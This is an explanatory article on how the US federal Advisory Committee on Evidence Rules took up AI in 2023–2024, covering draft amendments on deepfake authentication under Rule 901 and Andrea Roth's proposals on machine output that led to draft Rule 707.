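# How AI Evidence Reached the Agenda of the US Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2023–2024

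## The committee, the rules at issue and how AI came before it

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, a body of judges and lawyers, drafts amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence, which govern what US federal courts may admit at trial. Between October 2023 and November 2024, the committee considered whether artificial intelligence called for new rules, and it came to treat the subject as two problems. The first was deepfakes, which are images, audio or video fabricated or altered with AI that could pass as genuine. The second was machine output, meaning a result from software or a device, such as a DNA match score, that a party offers as true without a human expert to defend it. By November 2024, the committee had draft text on each.

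### Who drafts the rules, and how long it takes

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Agenda for Committee Meeting* (2023) for October lists nine members. Five were judges: three from federal trial courts, one from a federal appeals court and one from the Indiana Supreme Court. The others were two lawyers in private practice, a federal public defender and a senior Justice Department official. Patrick Schiltz, a federal trial judge in Minneapolis, was the chair. Members serve for a few years alongside their ordinary jobs, so they rely heavily on the reporter, a law professor who researches and drafts for them. Daniel Capra of Fordham has held that post since 1996. Before each meeting, members receive an agenda book, a published volume of memos and proposals in which Capra and the committee's consultant, Liesa Richter, set out the drafting options.

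The Advisory Committee can only propose rules. It sends its drafts to the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure, known as the Standing Committee, which decides whether to publish them for public comment. The Advisory Committee then revises a draft in light of the comments and resubmits it. If the Standing Committee approves, the draft goes to the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, then to the Supreme Court, and finally to Congress. The Court must send a new rule to Congress by May 1, and the rule takes effect on December 1 at the earliest unless Congress provides otherwise.

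Rule 107, on illustrative aids, is a fair example of the rulemaking process. An illustrative aid is a chart or diagram that helps jurors follow the evidence but is not itself evidence. The Advisory Committee approved a draft for public comment in the spring of 2022, according to its *Agenda for Committee Meeting* (2023) for April 2023. It received about 130 comments. Many lawyers objected to a clause that would have made them disclose their aids in advance, and the committee removed it. The committee also moved the provision from Rule 611 to a separate rule, according to its *Minutes of the Meeting of April 28, 2023* (2023). The rule could take effect no earlier than December 1, 2024, about two and a half years after the vote to publish, not counting the earlier drafting. Capra puts the minimum for the whole process at three years. The Standing Committee can also send a proposal back, as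 it did with draft safeguards for trials in which jurors may question witnesses. Some of its members thought that a rule on the practice would encourage it, and the Advisory Committee shelved the idea in April 2023.

In October 2023, Andrea Roth, an evidence scholar at Berkeley, suggested leaving the rules alone and adding a few sentences to their Committee Notes telling judges to examine machine evidence more closely. A Committee Note is the official explanation that accompanies a new or amended rule. *Discussion on Scholars' Suggestions for Amendments and Issues Raised by Artificial Intelligence*, a transcript published in the *Fordham Law Review* in 2024, records the exchange that followed. Daniel Coquillette, a consultant to the Standing Committee, replied that for forty years the practice had been to change a note only along with its rule. He said that many lawyers read only the rule,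 and that in 1988 Congress had complained that the committees were making policy in notes that escaped its review. Capra added that 28 U.S.C. § 2073(d) requires the drafters to supply both a proposed rule and an explanatory note, which the committee takes to mean that it cannot issue either without the other. The committee would therefore have to amend a rule before it could use a note to advise judges about AI.

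### Who decides whether evidence is genuine

Authentication means showing that an item of evidence is what the party offering it (the proponent) says it is. Capra gave the example of an employee who sues for sexual harassment and offers an email that she says came from her supervisor. The email proves something only if the supervisor sent it.

Under Rule 901(a), the employee needs enough evidence to support a finding that the supervisor wrote the email. This is the low standard of Rule 104(b), under which the judge asks whether a reasonable jury *could* find the email genuine. The supervisor's work address at the top and a mention of a meeting that only the two of them attended would probably be enough. Even if the judge suspects that a colleague forged the message, the jury will still see it, hear the supervisor deny writing it, and decide whether it is genuine.

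Rule 104(a) covers most other questions of admissibility, and it requires the judge to personally find the required fact more likely than not. A judge who applied that standard to the email and was not persuaded would keep it from the jury. In deciding a Rule 104(a) question, the judge may consider almost anything except privileged matter, even if the jury could never hear it. Evidence supporting authentication, however, must itself be admissible, because the judge is predicting what jurors could reasonably conclude from what they will hear.

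The drafters chose the low threshold for authentication because they thought jurors would correct any mistakes. If jurors decide that the supervisor never wrote the email, they disregard it and it does no real damage. That reasoning depends on jurors being able to tell when evidence is fake. Capra worried that a deepfake would clear the low threshold and the jury would then believe it.

Rule 901(b) lists examples of sufficient proof, and a proponent who satisfies any one of them overcomes the objection. For instance, a witness with knowledge can vouch for the item, or someone who knows a voice can identify it on a recording. The telltale contents of the employee's email fall under another example, "distinctive characteristics". Rule 901(b)(9) covers items produced by a process or system, and the proponent satisfies it with evidence that the process or system "produces an accurate result".

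Rule 902 goes further and lets some items in without an authenticating witness. Since 2017 it has included Rule 902(13), under which a qualified person can certify in writing that an electronic process generated a record. The opponent, the party objecting to the evidence, may contest the certificate but has to take the first step. When the committee considered this idea in 2014, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Minutes of the Meeting of October 24, 2014* (2014) explained that certification would show that the described system produced the item, but would not make the particular result indisputably reliable. Part of the concern was constitutional. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* the Supreme Court had found that an affidavit prepared for trial to certify a drug test result triggered the defendant's right to confront the witness behind it. A certificate that only authenticates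 another item does not trigger that right.

The test is stricter for expert witnesses. Rule 702 governs their testimony, and in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) the Supreme Court made trial judges responsible for checking that an expert's methods are reliable before the jury hears the opinion. The judge decides this under Rule 104(a), but Rule 702 did not state the standard of proof until an amendment took effect on December 1, 2023. Before then, Schiltz remarked, one had to consult Rule 104(a), an earlier Supreme Court case called *Bourjaily* and the Committee Notes to find it. Under the amended rule, the proponent must show the judge that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of them to the case.

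All of this concerns testimony by people. Roth pointed out to the committee that judges can examine a program under Rule 702 when a human expert relies on it, but the rule does not cover output that a party offers without a human expert. The party can instead rely on Rule 901(b)(9), which sets a lower threshold.

### How "accurate" came into Rule 901(b)(9)

Accuracy is an odd requirement for a rule on authentication, because a bathroom scale that reads ten pounds heavy still produces a genuine reading. Roth called Rule 901(b)(9) a "bizarre little rule" and traced its reference to accuracy to Jack Weinstein, the federal judge and evidence scholar who helped write the original rules. She said Weinstein asked in the late 1960s what the drafters meant to do about IBM counting machines.

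The Advisory Committee for the Rules of Evidence, the body that wrote the original rules, reached the provision on December 13, 1968, the last full day of drafting recorded in its minutes. Charles Joiner, a law school dean, had prepared a version that required testimony from someone who knew the process, together with an expert's opinion that the result fairly represented the facts. Weinstein suggested requiring "evidence" instead of testimony and using "accurate" to modify "result". The chairman then read out a text that no longer mentioned an expert. It required evidence describing the process "and showing that the result is accurate", and the committee adopted it. The minutes, which are a summary, contain no remark about IBM machines. Roth offered her version as the gist of what Weinstein said, and the minutes support at least the part about "accurate".

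Two things about that morning's work mattered later. Joiner's draft called for an expert, and that requirement disappeared without any recorded debate. The lack of such an expert is the main difficulty with machine output today. The 1968 wording also concerned *the* result in the case, while the present rule refers to a system that produces *an* accurate result, which reads more naturally as a question about the system in general. Under either wording, the showing is part of authentication, so the judge need only be convinced that a jury could reasonably think the machine was right.

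### The 2014 decision on digital messages

The committee had considered special authentication rules for other technologies before it took up AI. In April 2014 it held a symposium on electronic evidence at the University of Maine, which Fitzwater (2014), then the committee's chair, described in *Report of Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. Greg Joseph, one of the speakers, had drafted rules for authenticating email, web pages and text messages, with footnotes to the many cases he was codifying. The committee considered his draft rules that October and decided not to go ahead with them.

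When Capra recounted the episode to the committee in 2023, he gave four reasons against new rules. The existing rules were flexible enough. New ones would overlap with them and cause confusion. Judges given a list of factors would be tempted to weigh them all equally, when the right weights depended on the case. Finally, a rule takes at least three years to go from proposal to effect, so one about a particular technology could be obsolete by then. Capra called this the "MySpace problem", after the social network that had lost its users to Facebook. According to the 2014 minutes, the Standing Committee had also been discouraging notes that carried detail missing from the rule's text, which ruled out putting the guidance in a note. The members preferred a best-practices manual, since they could update it as the technology changed.

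The committee did pursue a narrower idea from the same symposium, the certificates that became Rule 902(13) and its companion for copied files, Rule 902(14). These rules changed the procedure for authentication but not the grounds for it. In May 2015, Sessions asked the Standing Committee to publish them for comment in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2015). They took effect in 2017, more than three years after the symposium, even though the change was modest and fairly popular.

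Capra thought the refusal had turned out well. Judges had gone on applying Rule 901 to digital messages without much trouble. In *United States v. Recio* (2018), for example, a federal appeals court accepted that a Facebook account belonged to the defendant because it carried his name, had an email address containing his name, held more than a hundred photographs of him, and showed birthday wishes posted to him. Defendants often answered such evidence by saying that somebody had hacked their account. Since anyone can say that, courts wanted some sign that it had happened before they would look into it. Capra cited *United States v. Safavian*, a 2006 ruling by a federal trial court in Washington, for the principle that a bare allegation of fabrication is no more a reason to exclude an electronic document than a paper one.

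This is decent evidence that Rule 901 can handle a new medium, but reported cases on hacked accounts don't give a complete picture. Kenneth Broun, then the committee's consultant, had raised this problem with published decisions at the 2014 meeting while reporting on a hearsay proposal. He cautioned that higher courts seldom review a trial judge's rulings on evidence. Deepfakes also raise a different question. In a hacking case the dispute is usually over who typed the words, which the surrounding facts often settle, whereas a deepfake recording may show something that never happened. Capra treated what the committee did in 2014 as relevant but not decisive, noting that it had changed its mind about other rules and that the danger of fakery might now be greater.

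### "A thinking meeting"

At the end of the committee's April 2023 meeting, Schiltz observed that the members would have a clean slate in the fall. Capra named two topics for the fall meeting. One was deepfakes and authentication, and the other was a hearsay exception. Schiltz suggested finding an expert on AI to educate the members.

The committee had no draft amendments left to work on because it had just finished two packages. The one with the new Rule 702 was about to take effect, and the one with Rule 107 had gone to the Supreme Court. Several members were also new. Schiltz wanted a "thinking meeting", with no votes on draft rules, and he had Capra invite leading evidence scholars to say what they would change if the choice were theirs. The two men chose deepfakes as a separate topic because they expected the issue to become important, not in response to a run of fake videos in federal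 trials.

The members met in Minneapolis on October 27, 2023, at the University of St. Thomas law school, which Schiltz had helped to found. The first four of the five scholars made proposals about evidence of people's past conduct. Jeffrey Bellin wanted to abolish Rule 609, which lets lawyers use old convictions to attack a witness's honesty, and Edward Imwinkelried wanted to clarify the neighboring rule on a witness's past misconduct. Hillel Bavli proposed tighter limits on evidence of a defendant's other bad acts. Erin Murphy asked for a rule on accusers who had made false accusations before. Roth spoke last, by video link, and proposed ways to test the reliability of machine output. She distinguished this from the next topic, deepfakes, which raise doubts about whether evidence is authentic. Her concern was that a machine's claim about the world might be wrong even if nobody had tampered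 with it.

Paul Grimm and Maura Grossman then gave the members a tutorial on AI and proposed an amendment to Rule 901(b)(9). Grimm is a retired federal judge who directs a judicial institute at Duke, and Grossman is a lawyer and a research professor of computer science at the University of Waterloo.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Minutes of the Meeting of October 27, 2023* (2023) record how the committee sorted the proposals that afternoon. It put Bellin's and Murphy's subjects on the spring agenda as possible amendments. It did not do the same for AI, although several members were interested in amendments and one argued for concentrating on topics like deepfakes before reopening the rule on other bad acts. Schiltz, who had said after Roth's talk that he needed "a lot more education" on machine evidence, proposed a full-day seminar on machine output and deepfakes, and the members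 agreed unanimously.

On December 1, Schiltz (2023) explained the delay to the Standing Committee in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. The members wanted to know how machines generate evidence, where the results go wrong and how human input affects them. They were also unsure whether any amendment would be out of date by the time it was enacted.

In the morning session, Schiltz spoke of holding the seminar in the spring. By the afternoon he was proposing the fall of 2024, to give Capra a year to plan, and he kept to that in his December report. The plan changed after he wrote the report, and the experts came in April 2024.

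## Deepfakes: the Grimm–Grossman proposal and Capra's response

Capra wrote the committee's first memo on deepfakes for the October 2023 meeting, though it is dated October 1, 2021, evidently by mistake. It appears in the agenda book just before Grimm and Grossman's proposal. Capra worried that deepfakes would clear the low threshold for authentication, and also that lawyers would start calling genuine recordings fake, so that judges might have to hold a hearing on almost every video. Fixing both problems at once is hard, because a stricter standard for all video would keep out more fakes but would also give lawyers more reason to challenge real recordings.

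### What other scholars had proposed

Rebecca Delfino, a professor at Loyola Law School in Los Angeles, wanted the judge alone to decide whether audiovisual evidence is genuine. Under her proposal, a judge who found a video more likely than not to be authentic would admit it, instruct the jurors to accept it as genuine, and forbid the lawyers to suggest that it was a deepfake. Capra doubted that jurors would obey. They might well judge the video for themselves, without the evidence about its origin that the judge had heard. He also questioned making such a dramatic change for all video, which courts had handled for about a hundred years. He suggested that the rule could keep half of the proposal. The judge would apply the higher Rule 104(a) standard, and the jury would then reach its own view, as it does with expert testimony.

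John Lamonaca had proposed a corroboration requirement in a 2020 law review article. At present, a witness can authenticate a video by testifying that it fairly shows what happened. Lamonaca thought witnesses could no longer vouch for videos this way, so he proposed letting a party demand a hearing where the proponent would have to corroborate the video with evidence from other sources. Capra saw the appeal, since outside evidence is one of the main ways to expose a fake. For example, a man shown at a bank in a video may be able to prove he was in the hospital that day. But Capra thought it was unwarranted to impose that expense on proponents for every surveillance video and wedding photograph.

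Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, wanted no change to the rules. Courts had coped with doctored photographs for 150 years, and she expected deepfakes to make authentication more expensive without making the rules inadequate. In a later article, which Capra's memo for the November 2024 meeting quotes, she added that a higher bar for authentication would put litigants with fewer resources at a disadvantage. Her concern about cost applies especially to Taurus Myhand's 2024 suggestion that every video should need an affidavit from a forensic expert. Capra rejected that suggestion as too slow and expensive.

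Capra himself preferred to require the opponent to first give some reason to doubt the evidence. In *People v. Gonzales* (2019), a Colorado appeals court had refused to impose strict requirements on every recording merely because falsification is always possible. It said that judges should usually scrutinize a recording more closely once the opponent plausibly claims it was falsified. Capra would accept either a technical analysis or evidence that the event was implausible, and would then expect the proponent to offer something more. He also raised the possibility of a higher standard of proof at that point. His draft a year later combined the initial showing by the opponent with the higher standard for the proponent.

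### Grossman's tutorial

At the October meeting, Grossman played a fake recording of Joe Biden asking someone named Janice to transfer $10,000 from the treasury account to Capra's checking account. She had made it for free in a few seconds. The imitation was imperfect, but she said she could do a lot of mischief with a little money, a little time and about three seconds of someone's voice.

Capra and Grossman both explained deepfakes through generative adversarial networks, in which one program generates an image while a second tries to tell it from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. They concluded that forgers could use any better detector to train a program to make better fakes. Their explanation describes an older generation of the technology. Most image and video generators now rely on diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a picture by removing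 the noise in steps, and training them doesn't require a rival detector. Forgers can still check their work against detection software, so fakes and detectors continue to improve in response to each other even without adversarial networks.

Grossman called Capra's second worry the "liar's dividend". Once people know that any recording could be fake, a guilty person can dismiss a real one. Some defendants prosecuted over the January 6 attack on the Capitol had tried this. Capra noted in his next memo, in the Advisory Committee's April 2024 agenda book, that the courts had rejected such claims when nothing supported them.

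She told the committee that jurors are 650 percent more likely to believe evidence if it is audiovisual. The proposal's written rationale uses the same figure for a different claim, that jurors are 650 percent more likely to *retain* information when video accompanies oral testimony. She took the figure from Delfino's law review article, not directly from an experiment. Because people can remember a video and still think it is fake, a retention figure does not show whether jurors would believe a deepfake.

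Grossman had stronger evidence in a 2010 study by Kimberley Wade and two colleagues. According to Grossman, about half of the people who saw a doctored video of a card game were willing to swear that they had witnessed cheating that never happened. That result does concern belief, but it predates deepfakes, so it shows the power of fake video in general rather than a danger specific to AI.

### The first version, and a voicemail from "Bill"

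In October 2023 Grimm and Grossman proposed replacing "accurate" with "reliable" in both Rule 901(b)(9) and Rule 902(13), the rule on certificates. They also proposed adding a paragraph on AI to Rule 901(b)(9). If the proponent conceded that AI had generated an item, or the opponent gave "a factual basis for suspecting" so, the proponent would have to describe the software and show that it "produced reliable results in this instance". (The agenda book prints "proponent" in both places, which would leave the party offering the evidence to cast suspicion on it. A later printing has "opponent", which is how Capra read it.)

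The new wording reflected Grossman's distinction between validity and reliability. A process is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and reliable if it does so consistently in similar circumstances. A broken watch is accurate twice a day, but it is not reliable. Grimm gave the example of facial recognition software trained mostly on white men, which might match them well but fail with everyone else. In October, Grimm and Grossman used "reliable" to mean both valid and reliable, because Rule 702 already uses the word that way.

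This would work for a facial recognition match, since the proponent can say which program produced it, but it would work badly for a recording whose origin is in dispute. Grimm gives the example of a man who offers a threatening voicemail as evidence and testifies that he has known Bill for ten years and recognizes Bill's voice. Five witnesses for Bill will say that Bill was somewhere else at the time and could not have left the message.

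Under current law, the voice identification is enough to authenticate the message. The jury hears the threat and Bill's witnesses, then decides who is right. Under the October proposal, Bill's evidence might require the man to describe the software that made the voicemail, even though he maintains that no software made it. He could probably avoid this requirement, because Rule 901(b)(9) is only one example of sufficient proof, and recognizing a voice satisfies another, Rule 901(b)(5).

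John Siffert, a committee member, asked whether a judge could keep out such evidence under Rule 403, which lets judges exclude relevant evidence when dangers such as unfair prejudice substantially outweigh its probative value (its power to prove something). Grimm thought a judge could make the argument if the evidence for and against authenticity was nearly even and the message was damning enough. Capra disagreed. He said that under Rule 403 a judge considers the probative value that evidence has *if the jury believes it*, so doubts about whether it is genuine are not weighed.

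### The April 2024 version

By April 2024 Grimm and Grossman had divided their proposal in two. A revised Rule 901(b)(9) dealt with items the proponent admitted were made by AI, and now required "valid and reliable" results. A new Rule 901(c) would apply to disputed items, however the proponent chose to authenticate them. It covered "computer-generated or other electronic evidence" and avoided the word "deepfake", which the two did not consider a technical term.

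Under this draft Rule 901(c), the opponent would have to persuade the judge that the item was more likely than not fabricated or altered. The judge could then admit it only if the proponent showed that "its probative value outweighs its prejudicial effect" on the opponent. Grimm and Grossman took this test from the rule on using past convictions against a defendant who testifies. If the opponent did not persuade the judge, the item would go to the jury as it would now.

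Bill would therefore need to convince the judge that the voicemail was probably fake. If the judge thought it equally likely to be real or fake, the jury would hear it. If he convinced her, she would then have to weigh the value of a message she had just found was probably fake.

Capra's main objection, in his April 1 memo, was that no one can weigh an item's probative value before knowing whether it is authentic. In an assault trial, a photograph of the defendant punching the victim is highly probative if it is real and irrelevant if it is not. The prejudice Grimm and Grossman had in mind was presumably the risk that the picture was a deepfake. Once the proponent proves it genuine, that risk is gone, and no prejudice remains to weigh against its probative value. At the April meeting, Schiltz asked more bluntly how a judge could ever admit evidence that the opponent had shown to be fabricated,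 according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Minutes of the Meeting of April 19, 2024* (2024).

A judge might sensibly admit an item that had only been altered. Capra imagined a photograph of nine people to which a forger has added Taylor Swift, which is still good evidence that one of the others was there. A party might also have used AI to filter background noise out of an audio recording. In both cases, he argued, the judge should ask whether the item is authentic for the purpose at hand. He suggested that once the opponent had shown enough, the proponent should have to prove that the item was more likely than not authentic. He acknowledged that this would apply the Rule 104(a) standard to authentication, where every other question falls under Rule 104(b), but thought that the difficulty of detecting deepfakes might justify it.

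The best defense of the weighing test came later, in an article by the lawyer Ralph Losey that Capra excerpted for the committee that fall. Losey argued that authenticity is often a matter of degree, and that when it is a close question, the judge should admit an item that could do little harm and exclude one that could decide the case. That is reasonable under uncertainty, but the April draft called for weighing only after the judge had found the item probably fake, when the question was no longer close. Losey also accused Capra of persuading the committee to do nothing in an emergency. Capra replied that he wished he had the power that the "overheated author" credited him with.

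Capra also had two smaller objections: he thought that separating "valid" from "reliable" might complicate the rule for little benefit, and he pointed out that machine-learning specialists do use "accuracy" as a measure, although Grimm and Grossman had rejected the word. He wanted to wait because courts had handled claims of hacked accounts by demanding some evidence of hacking, and they might handle deepfake claims the same way. Digital watermarks and fingerprints might also make genuine recordings easier to verify, although Grossman had been skeptical about watermarks in October because people can remove them and criminals will not use them. Capra conceded that there was a case for acting, since deepfakes might be far more common than hacked accounts and judges could find a concrete standard more useful than principles scattered through the case law.

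### Is a deepfake different from a forgery?

Capra also asked for comments from Rebecca Wexler, a Berkeley law professor who was due to speak on the April panel. She broadly supported the amendments but did not see why they should apply only to AI or electronic evidence. Programs that people write by hand can also fail in unexpected conditions, or even once in every hundred runs on the same data. She also wrote that there was no evidence that a deepfaked photograph is harder to expose than a forged note. Examining either one may not show whether it is fake, and the court then has to rely on the circumstances and on which witnesses it believes.

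At the panel, Wexler argued that the possibility of deepfakes required no change to the rules, because federal courts had long managed forgery under the existing standards. She made one possible exception for Rule 901(b)(5), the provision on identifying voices, which the voicemail's recipient would rely on. The recipient's ten years of knowing Bill are good evidence that the voice isn't a human impersonator's, but much weaker evidence that it isn't a clone of Bill's own. Capra promised to look at the provision.

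Grimm and Grossman had already called AI a "game changer" in their reply to Wexler's written comments. They wrote that people without special training could no longer spot a deepfake, that anyone with a computer could make one for free in under ten minutes, and that most detection tools did not work well. By contrast, a file's metadata readily shows when someone has edited a photograph in Photoshop. They also preferred to change the rules in small steps and noted that Rules 901 and 902 already contain special provisions for particular kinds of evidence.

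The comparison with Photoshop does not answer Wexler's example, because a forged note has no metadata either. Their better argument is that if anyone can fabricate a recording in minutes, courts may see many more fakes than when forgery took skill, even if each is no harder to expose. But this was a prediction, and Capra agreed at the April meeting that very few cases had addressed the issue.

### The November 2024 draft

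Grimm and Grossman revised their text again for the November meeting. They lowered the opponent's burden to showing that a jury *could* reasonably find that AI had altered or fabricated the item. That partly answered Schiltz, since a judge would no longer be admitting something already proved fake. They kept the weighing test, arguing that jurors cannot "un-remember" a vivid recording even if told it may be fake.

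That same year, though, Grimm, Grossman and several colleagues published advice for judges in national security cases that recommended a similar weighing under the existing Rule 403. Capra asked how an amendment would help if judges could already do this.

Capra's redraft, in the November agenda book (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2024), kept the lower threshold from the Grimm–Grossman proposal but replaced the weighing test with the one he had suggested in April. According to the draft Committee Note, a bare claim of "deepfake" should not make the court and the proponent spend time and money on an inquiry, and the higher standard is justified because anyone can make a deepfake cheaply. Capra also returned to the word "reliable" alone in Rule 901(b)(9), but offered that amendment only in case the committee did not adopt draft Rule 707, his separate rule on machine output.

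| Version of draft Rule 901(c) | What the opponent must show | What the proponent must then show |
|---|---|---|
| Grimm and Grossman, April 2024 | The item is more likely than not fabricated or altered | Its probative value outweighs its prejudicial effect |
| Grimm and Grossman, revised for November 2024 | A jury could reasonably find that AI altered or fabricated it | Its probative value outweighs its prejudicial effect |
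| Capra, for the November 2024 meeting | A jury could reasonably find that AI altered or fabricated it | It is more likely than not authentic |
| The committee, after the November 2024 meeting | A jury could reasonably find that AI fabricated it | It is more likely than not authentic |

The last version, which the committee had decided to hold in reserve, appears in the December 2024 report of Jesse Furman, Schiltz's successor as chair. Without the word "altered", the rule would seem to leave most enhanced recordings to other rules, which may be adequate. In *Washington v. Puloka* (2024), for example, a state trial judge relied on the state's ordinary test for expert methods to exclude a defense video that an expert had sharpened with AI. A prosecution expert testified that the software had added about sixteen times as many pixels as the original contained and had changed the shape and color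 of some objects.

Under the November draft, Bill would no longer have to prove that the voicemail was fake. His five witnesses would probably be enough to start the inquiry, and the recipient would then have to persuade the judge that the voice was more likely than not Bill's. If the judge thought both possibilities equally likely, the jury would not hear the message, whereas under the April draft it would have. A judge with a firm view would probably reach the same result under either draft. The change matters most in close cases and for opponents who can raise a real doubt but cannot afford to prove a forgery.

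The wording makes Bill's challenge difficult because his witnesses show that he did not leave the message, but not that AI generated it. James Cooney, another member, raised this problem in October 2023, objecting that "it's not me" is a different claim from "it's AI". Grimm thought such evidence was enough to suggest a deepfake, and Capra's hospital example suggests the same, but a judge could read the text more strictly.

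Bill would have a harder case if he had spent that Saturday at home alone. He could only deny leaving the voicemail, and Grimm had said that a denial should not trigger the inquiry. Unless Bill could pay for a technical analysis that found something wrong with the recording, the jury would hear it just as it would today.

The draft also depends on judges being good at detecting fakes. Schiltz had asked in October 2023 why he would be any better than a juror at telling a real picture from a fake one. Grimm answered that a judge can hold a hearing first, order the parties to disclose information and learn from one case to the next. Grossman added that judges would at least know what to ask about an algorithm's training, testing and error rate. Those questions help more when a party admits to using AI than when, for example, the recipient of a voicemail insists that no algorithm was involved.

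## Machine output: Andrea Roth's proposal and the first draft of Rule 707

When a party offers machine output as evidence, both sides usually agree that a machine produced it but dispute whether the result is right. In October 2023, Andrea Roth showed the committee a printout from an Intoxilyzer 5000, a breath-testing machine, that gave someone's blood alcohol level as 0.15. If a police officer had written that figure in a letter, the letter would be hearsay, a statement made outside court that a party offers to prove its contents are true. Courts generally exclude hearsay because the opponent cannot cross-examine the person who made the statement. Roth argued that the printout contains the same kind of claim as the letter, but that the rules have no comparable safeguard for machine output.

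### Why the hearsay rule does not help

Simply extending the hearsay rule to machines would not work. The rule pushes parties to bring the speaker to court, where jurors can watch the speaker answer questions, but a breath tester's result is no more credible if the machine prints it in the courtroom. Some courts still treated machine output as hearsay. A federal appeals court did so with a computer-generated report in *United States v. Blackburn* (1993), and Delaware's highest court excluded MapQuest estimates of driving times as hearsay in 2008. Roth told the committee that this approach was just wrong. She regarded cross-examination as a way to find out what jurors need to know to judge a statement. With a machine, jurors would have to learn it from other sources, such as test records and the results of earlier runs.

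Machine output can also help a defendant. In one criminal case, the question was whether the defendant had written a tweet confessing to the crime. A computer scientist trained three classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) on sets of tweets by the defendant and by others with access to his account. All three indicated that he was not the author. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because programs trained on the same tweets can share the same mistakes.

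Roth's best evidence that such programs can be wrong was *New York v. Hillary*, a 2016 prosecution in upstate New York. Two programs, TrueAllele and STRmix, reached very different results on the same DNA data. Both do probabilistic genotyping, which estimates how well a suspect's DNA explains a mixture from several people. The company behind one of them later explained how to reconcile the results. But the explanation depended on small differences in the programs' assumptions, and Roth doubted that even a short cross-examination of the programmer would reveal them. A jury that saw only one of the results would have no reason to suspect a problem.

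Capra asked how this differed from two human experts who start from different assumptions, since courts let both testify. James Cooney replied that with machines there may be no live witness. Judge Valerie Caproni, another member, added that a DNA sample is sometimes too small to test twice, so the defendant faces powerful evidence with no real way to rebut it. Roth pointed out that in *Hillary* both programs had worked from data a laboratory had already extracted, so a second opinion did not require more DNA.

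### One DNA match, with and without an expert

In her written proposal, included in the October 2023 agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, Roth imagines a prosecution that rests mainly on a DNA program's analysis of a gun. According to the program's output, three people's DNA is on the gun, and the findings are at least "49 Million times more likely" if the defendant was one of the three than if all of them were unrelated strangers.

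That figure is a likelihood ratio, the probability of getting these DNA findings if the defendant contributed divided by the probability of getting them if he did not. The odds that his DNA is on the gun are a different number, which one gets by multiplying the ratio by the odds based on the other evidence. If the other evidence made the odds one to a million, the DNA result would raise them to 49 to 1. Roth worried that a ratio might be off by a factor of 100 and jurors would be unable to tell. If the true ratio were 490,000, the odds would be only about 1 to 2, and the DNA would more likely than not be someone else's. The ratio also depends on the program's assumption that there were three unrelated contributors. If the defendant's brother had handled the gun, comparing the defendant with strangers could be badly misleading.

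Suppose first that the prosecution calls an analyst who relies on the program. The evidence must be relevant, and the prosecution must authenticate the report. The analyst's opinion must also satisfy Rule 702, so the prosecution has to persuade the judge that, more likely than not, the program is a reliable method and the analyst applied it reliably to this mixture. The defense can contest this at a *Daubert* hearing. If it loses, it can still cross-examine the analyst in front of the jury.

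If the prosecution instead offers the report with only a certificate under Rule 902(13), the report must still be relevant and authentic. But the person who signs the certificate can state that the program produces an accurate result, and the judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could accept that. Rule 702 applies only when an expert testifies, so the prosecution can avoid its stricter test by not calling one, which also leaves the defense with nobody to cross-examine.

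This example was hypothetical. At the April 2024 panel, Roth acknowledged that parties present most machine-generated evidence through an expert, according to the minutes of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules. She also thought that judges probably held the rest to standards like *Daubert*'s, although the rules gave them no authority to do so. The rules therefore have a clear gap, but it may not affect many trials.

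Roth was also dissatisfied with the first route. *Daubert* hearings on software, she wrote, generally rely on existing validation studies and competing experts. In a validation study, testers run the program on mixtures whose contributors they know. The study can show how often the program implicates someone whose DNA is absent, but it reveals much less about whether 49 million is the right number. Developers have often run these studies themselves. According to Roth, TrueAllele's owner refused to license the program to independent researchers, and STRmix's license had conditions that no researcher who meant to publish could meet.

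### Roth's amendments

Roth's main proposal was to add a second part to Rule 702. If a machine's output would be expert testimony if it came from a person, the proponent would have to make the showing that Rule 702 requires for an expert. Roth also required that the opponent have reasonable access to the inputs and data, and that the proponent show that the system was reliable under conditions "substantially similar to those in the case". For example, a study of two-person DNA mixtures would not be enough to admit a result from a five-person mixture. She exempted "basic scientific instruments and tools" because courts already had a body of law on devices such as thermometers, barometers and sextants.

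She also proposed a change to Rule 806, which lets a party attack the credibility of an absent hearsay speaker as if that person had testified. Her version would let parties attack machine output in the same way and use the machine's earlier inconsistent or false results. Some DNA programs calculate several ratios for a sample before arriving at a final one. Roth said litigants had tried and failed to get those earlier runs.

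In case the committee did not want to change Rule 702, Roth offered a longer list of conditions for Rule 901(b)(9), which she repeated in Rule 902(13). The proponent would have to show a "reliable" result instead of an "accurate" one. Except with basic instruments, it would also have to show that:

- the opponent had fair access to the system before trial;
- an independent body, with no financial stake, had tested the system under similar conditions;
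- independent researchers could use the system to audit it;
- the source code was public, or the developer had given the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) access to it;
- in a criminal case, the proponent had disclosed any earlier output that the Jencks Act would cover if the machine were a witness;
- in a criminal case, the proponent had not used a trade-secret privilege to block access to the system or its code.

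The Jencks Act, a federal statute, requires prosecutors to hand over a government witness's earlier statements after the witness testifies. NIST's part in the scheme was modeled on the Food and Drug Administration, which examines drug companies' confidential information without publishing it. Roth said she was not asking developers to give their source code to the other side, though the last condition would stop a prosecutor from citing trade secrecy to withhold it. Paul Grimm, speaking after her, noted that in civil cases a trade secret justifies restricting who sees the information but not refusing to disclose it.

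Her written proposal also included a substitute for cross-examination. The opponent could send a reasonable number of written questions about the output, like those a lawyer might ask a human witness, and would be entitled to timely answers.

### Capra's shorter rule

In his April 1 memo, in the April 2024 agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, Capra wrote that it would be a stretch to call machine-learning output the opinion of an expert witness, so he thought there was arguably a gap in the rules. But the committee had just amended Rule 702, and he thought it was a bad idea to keep tinkering with a rule. Roth's two additional requirements might already be implicit in Rule 702 once judges applied it to machines, in which case they could go in a Committee Note.

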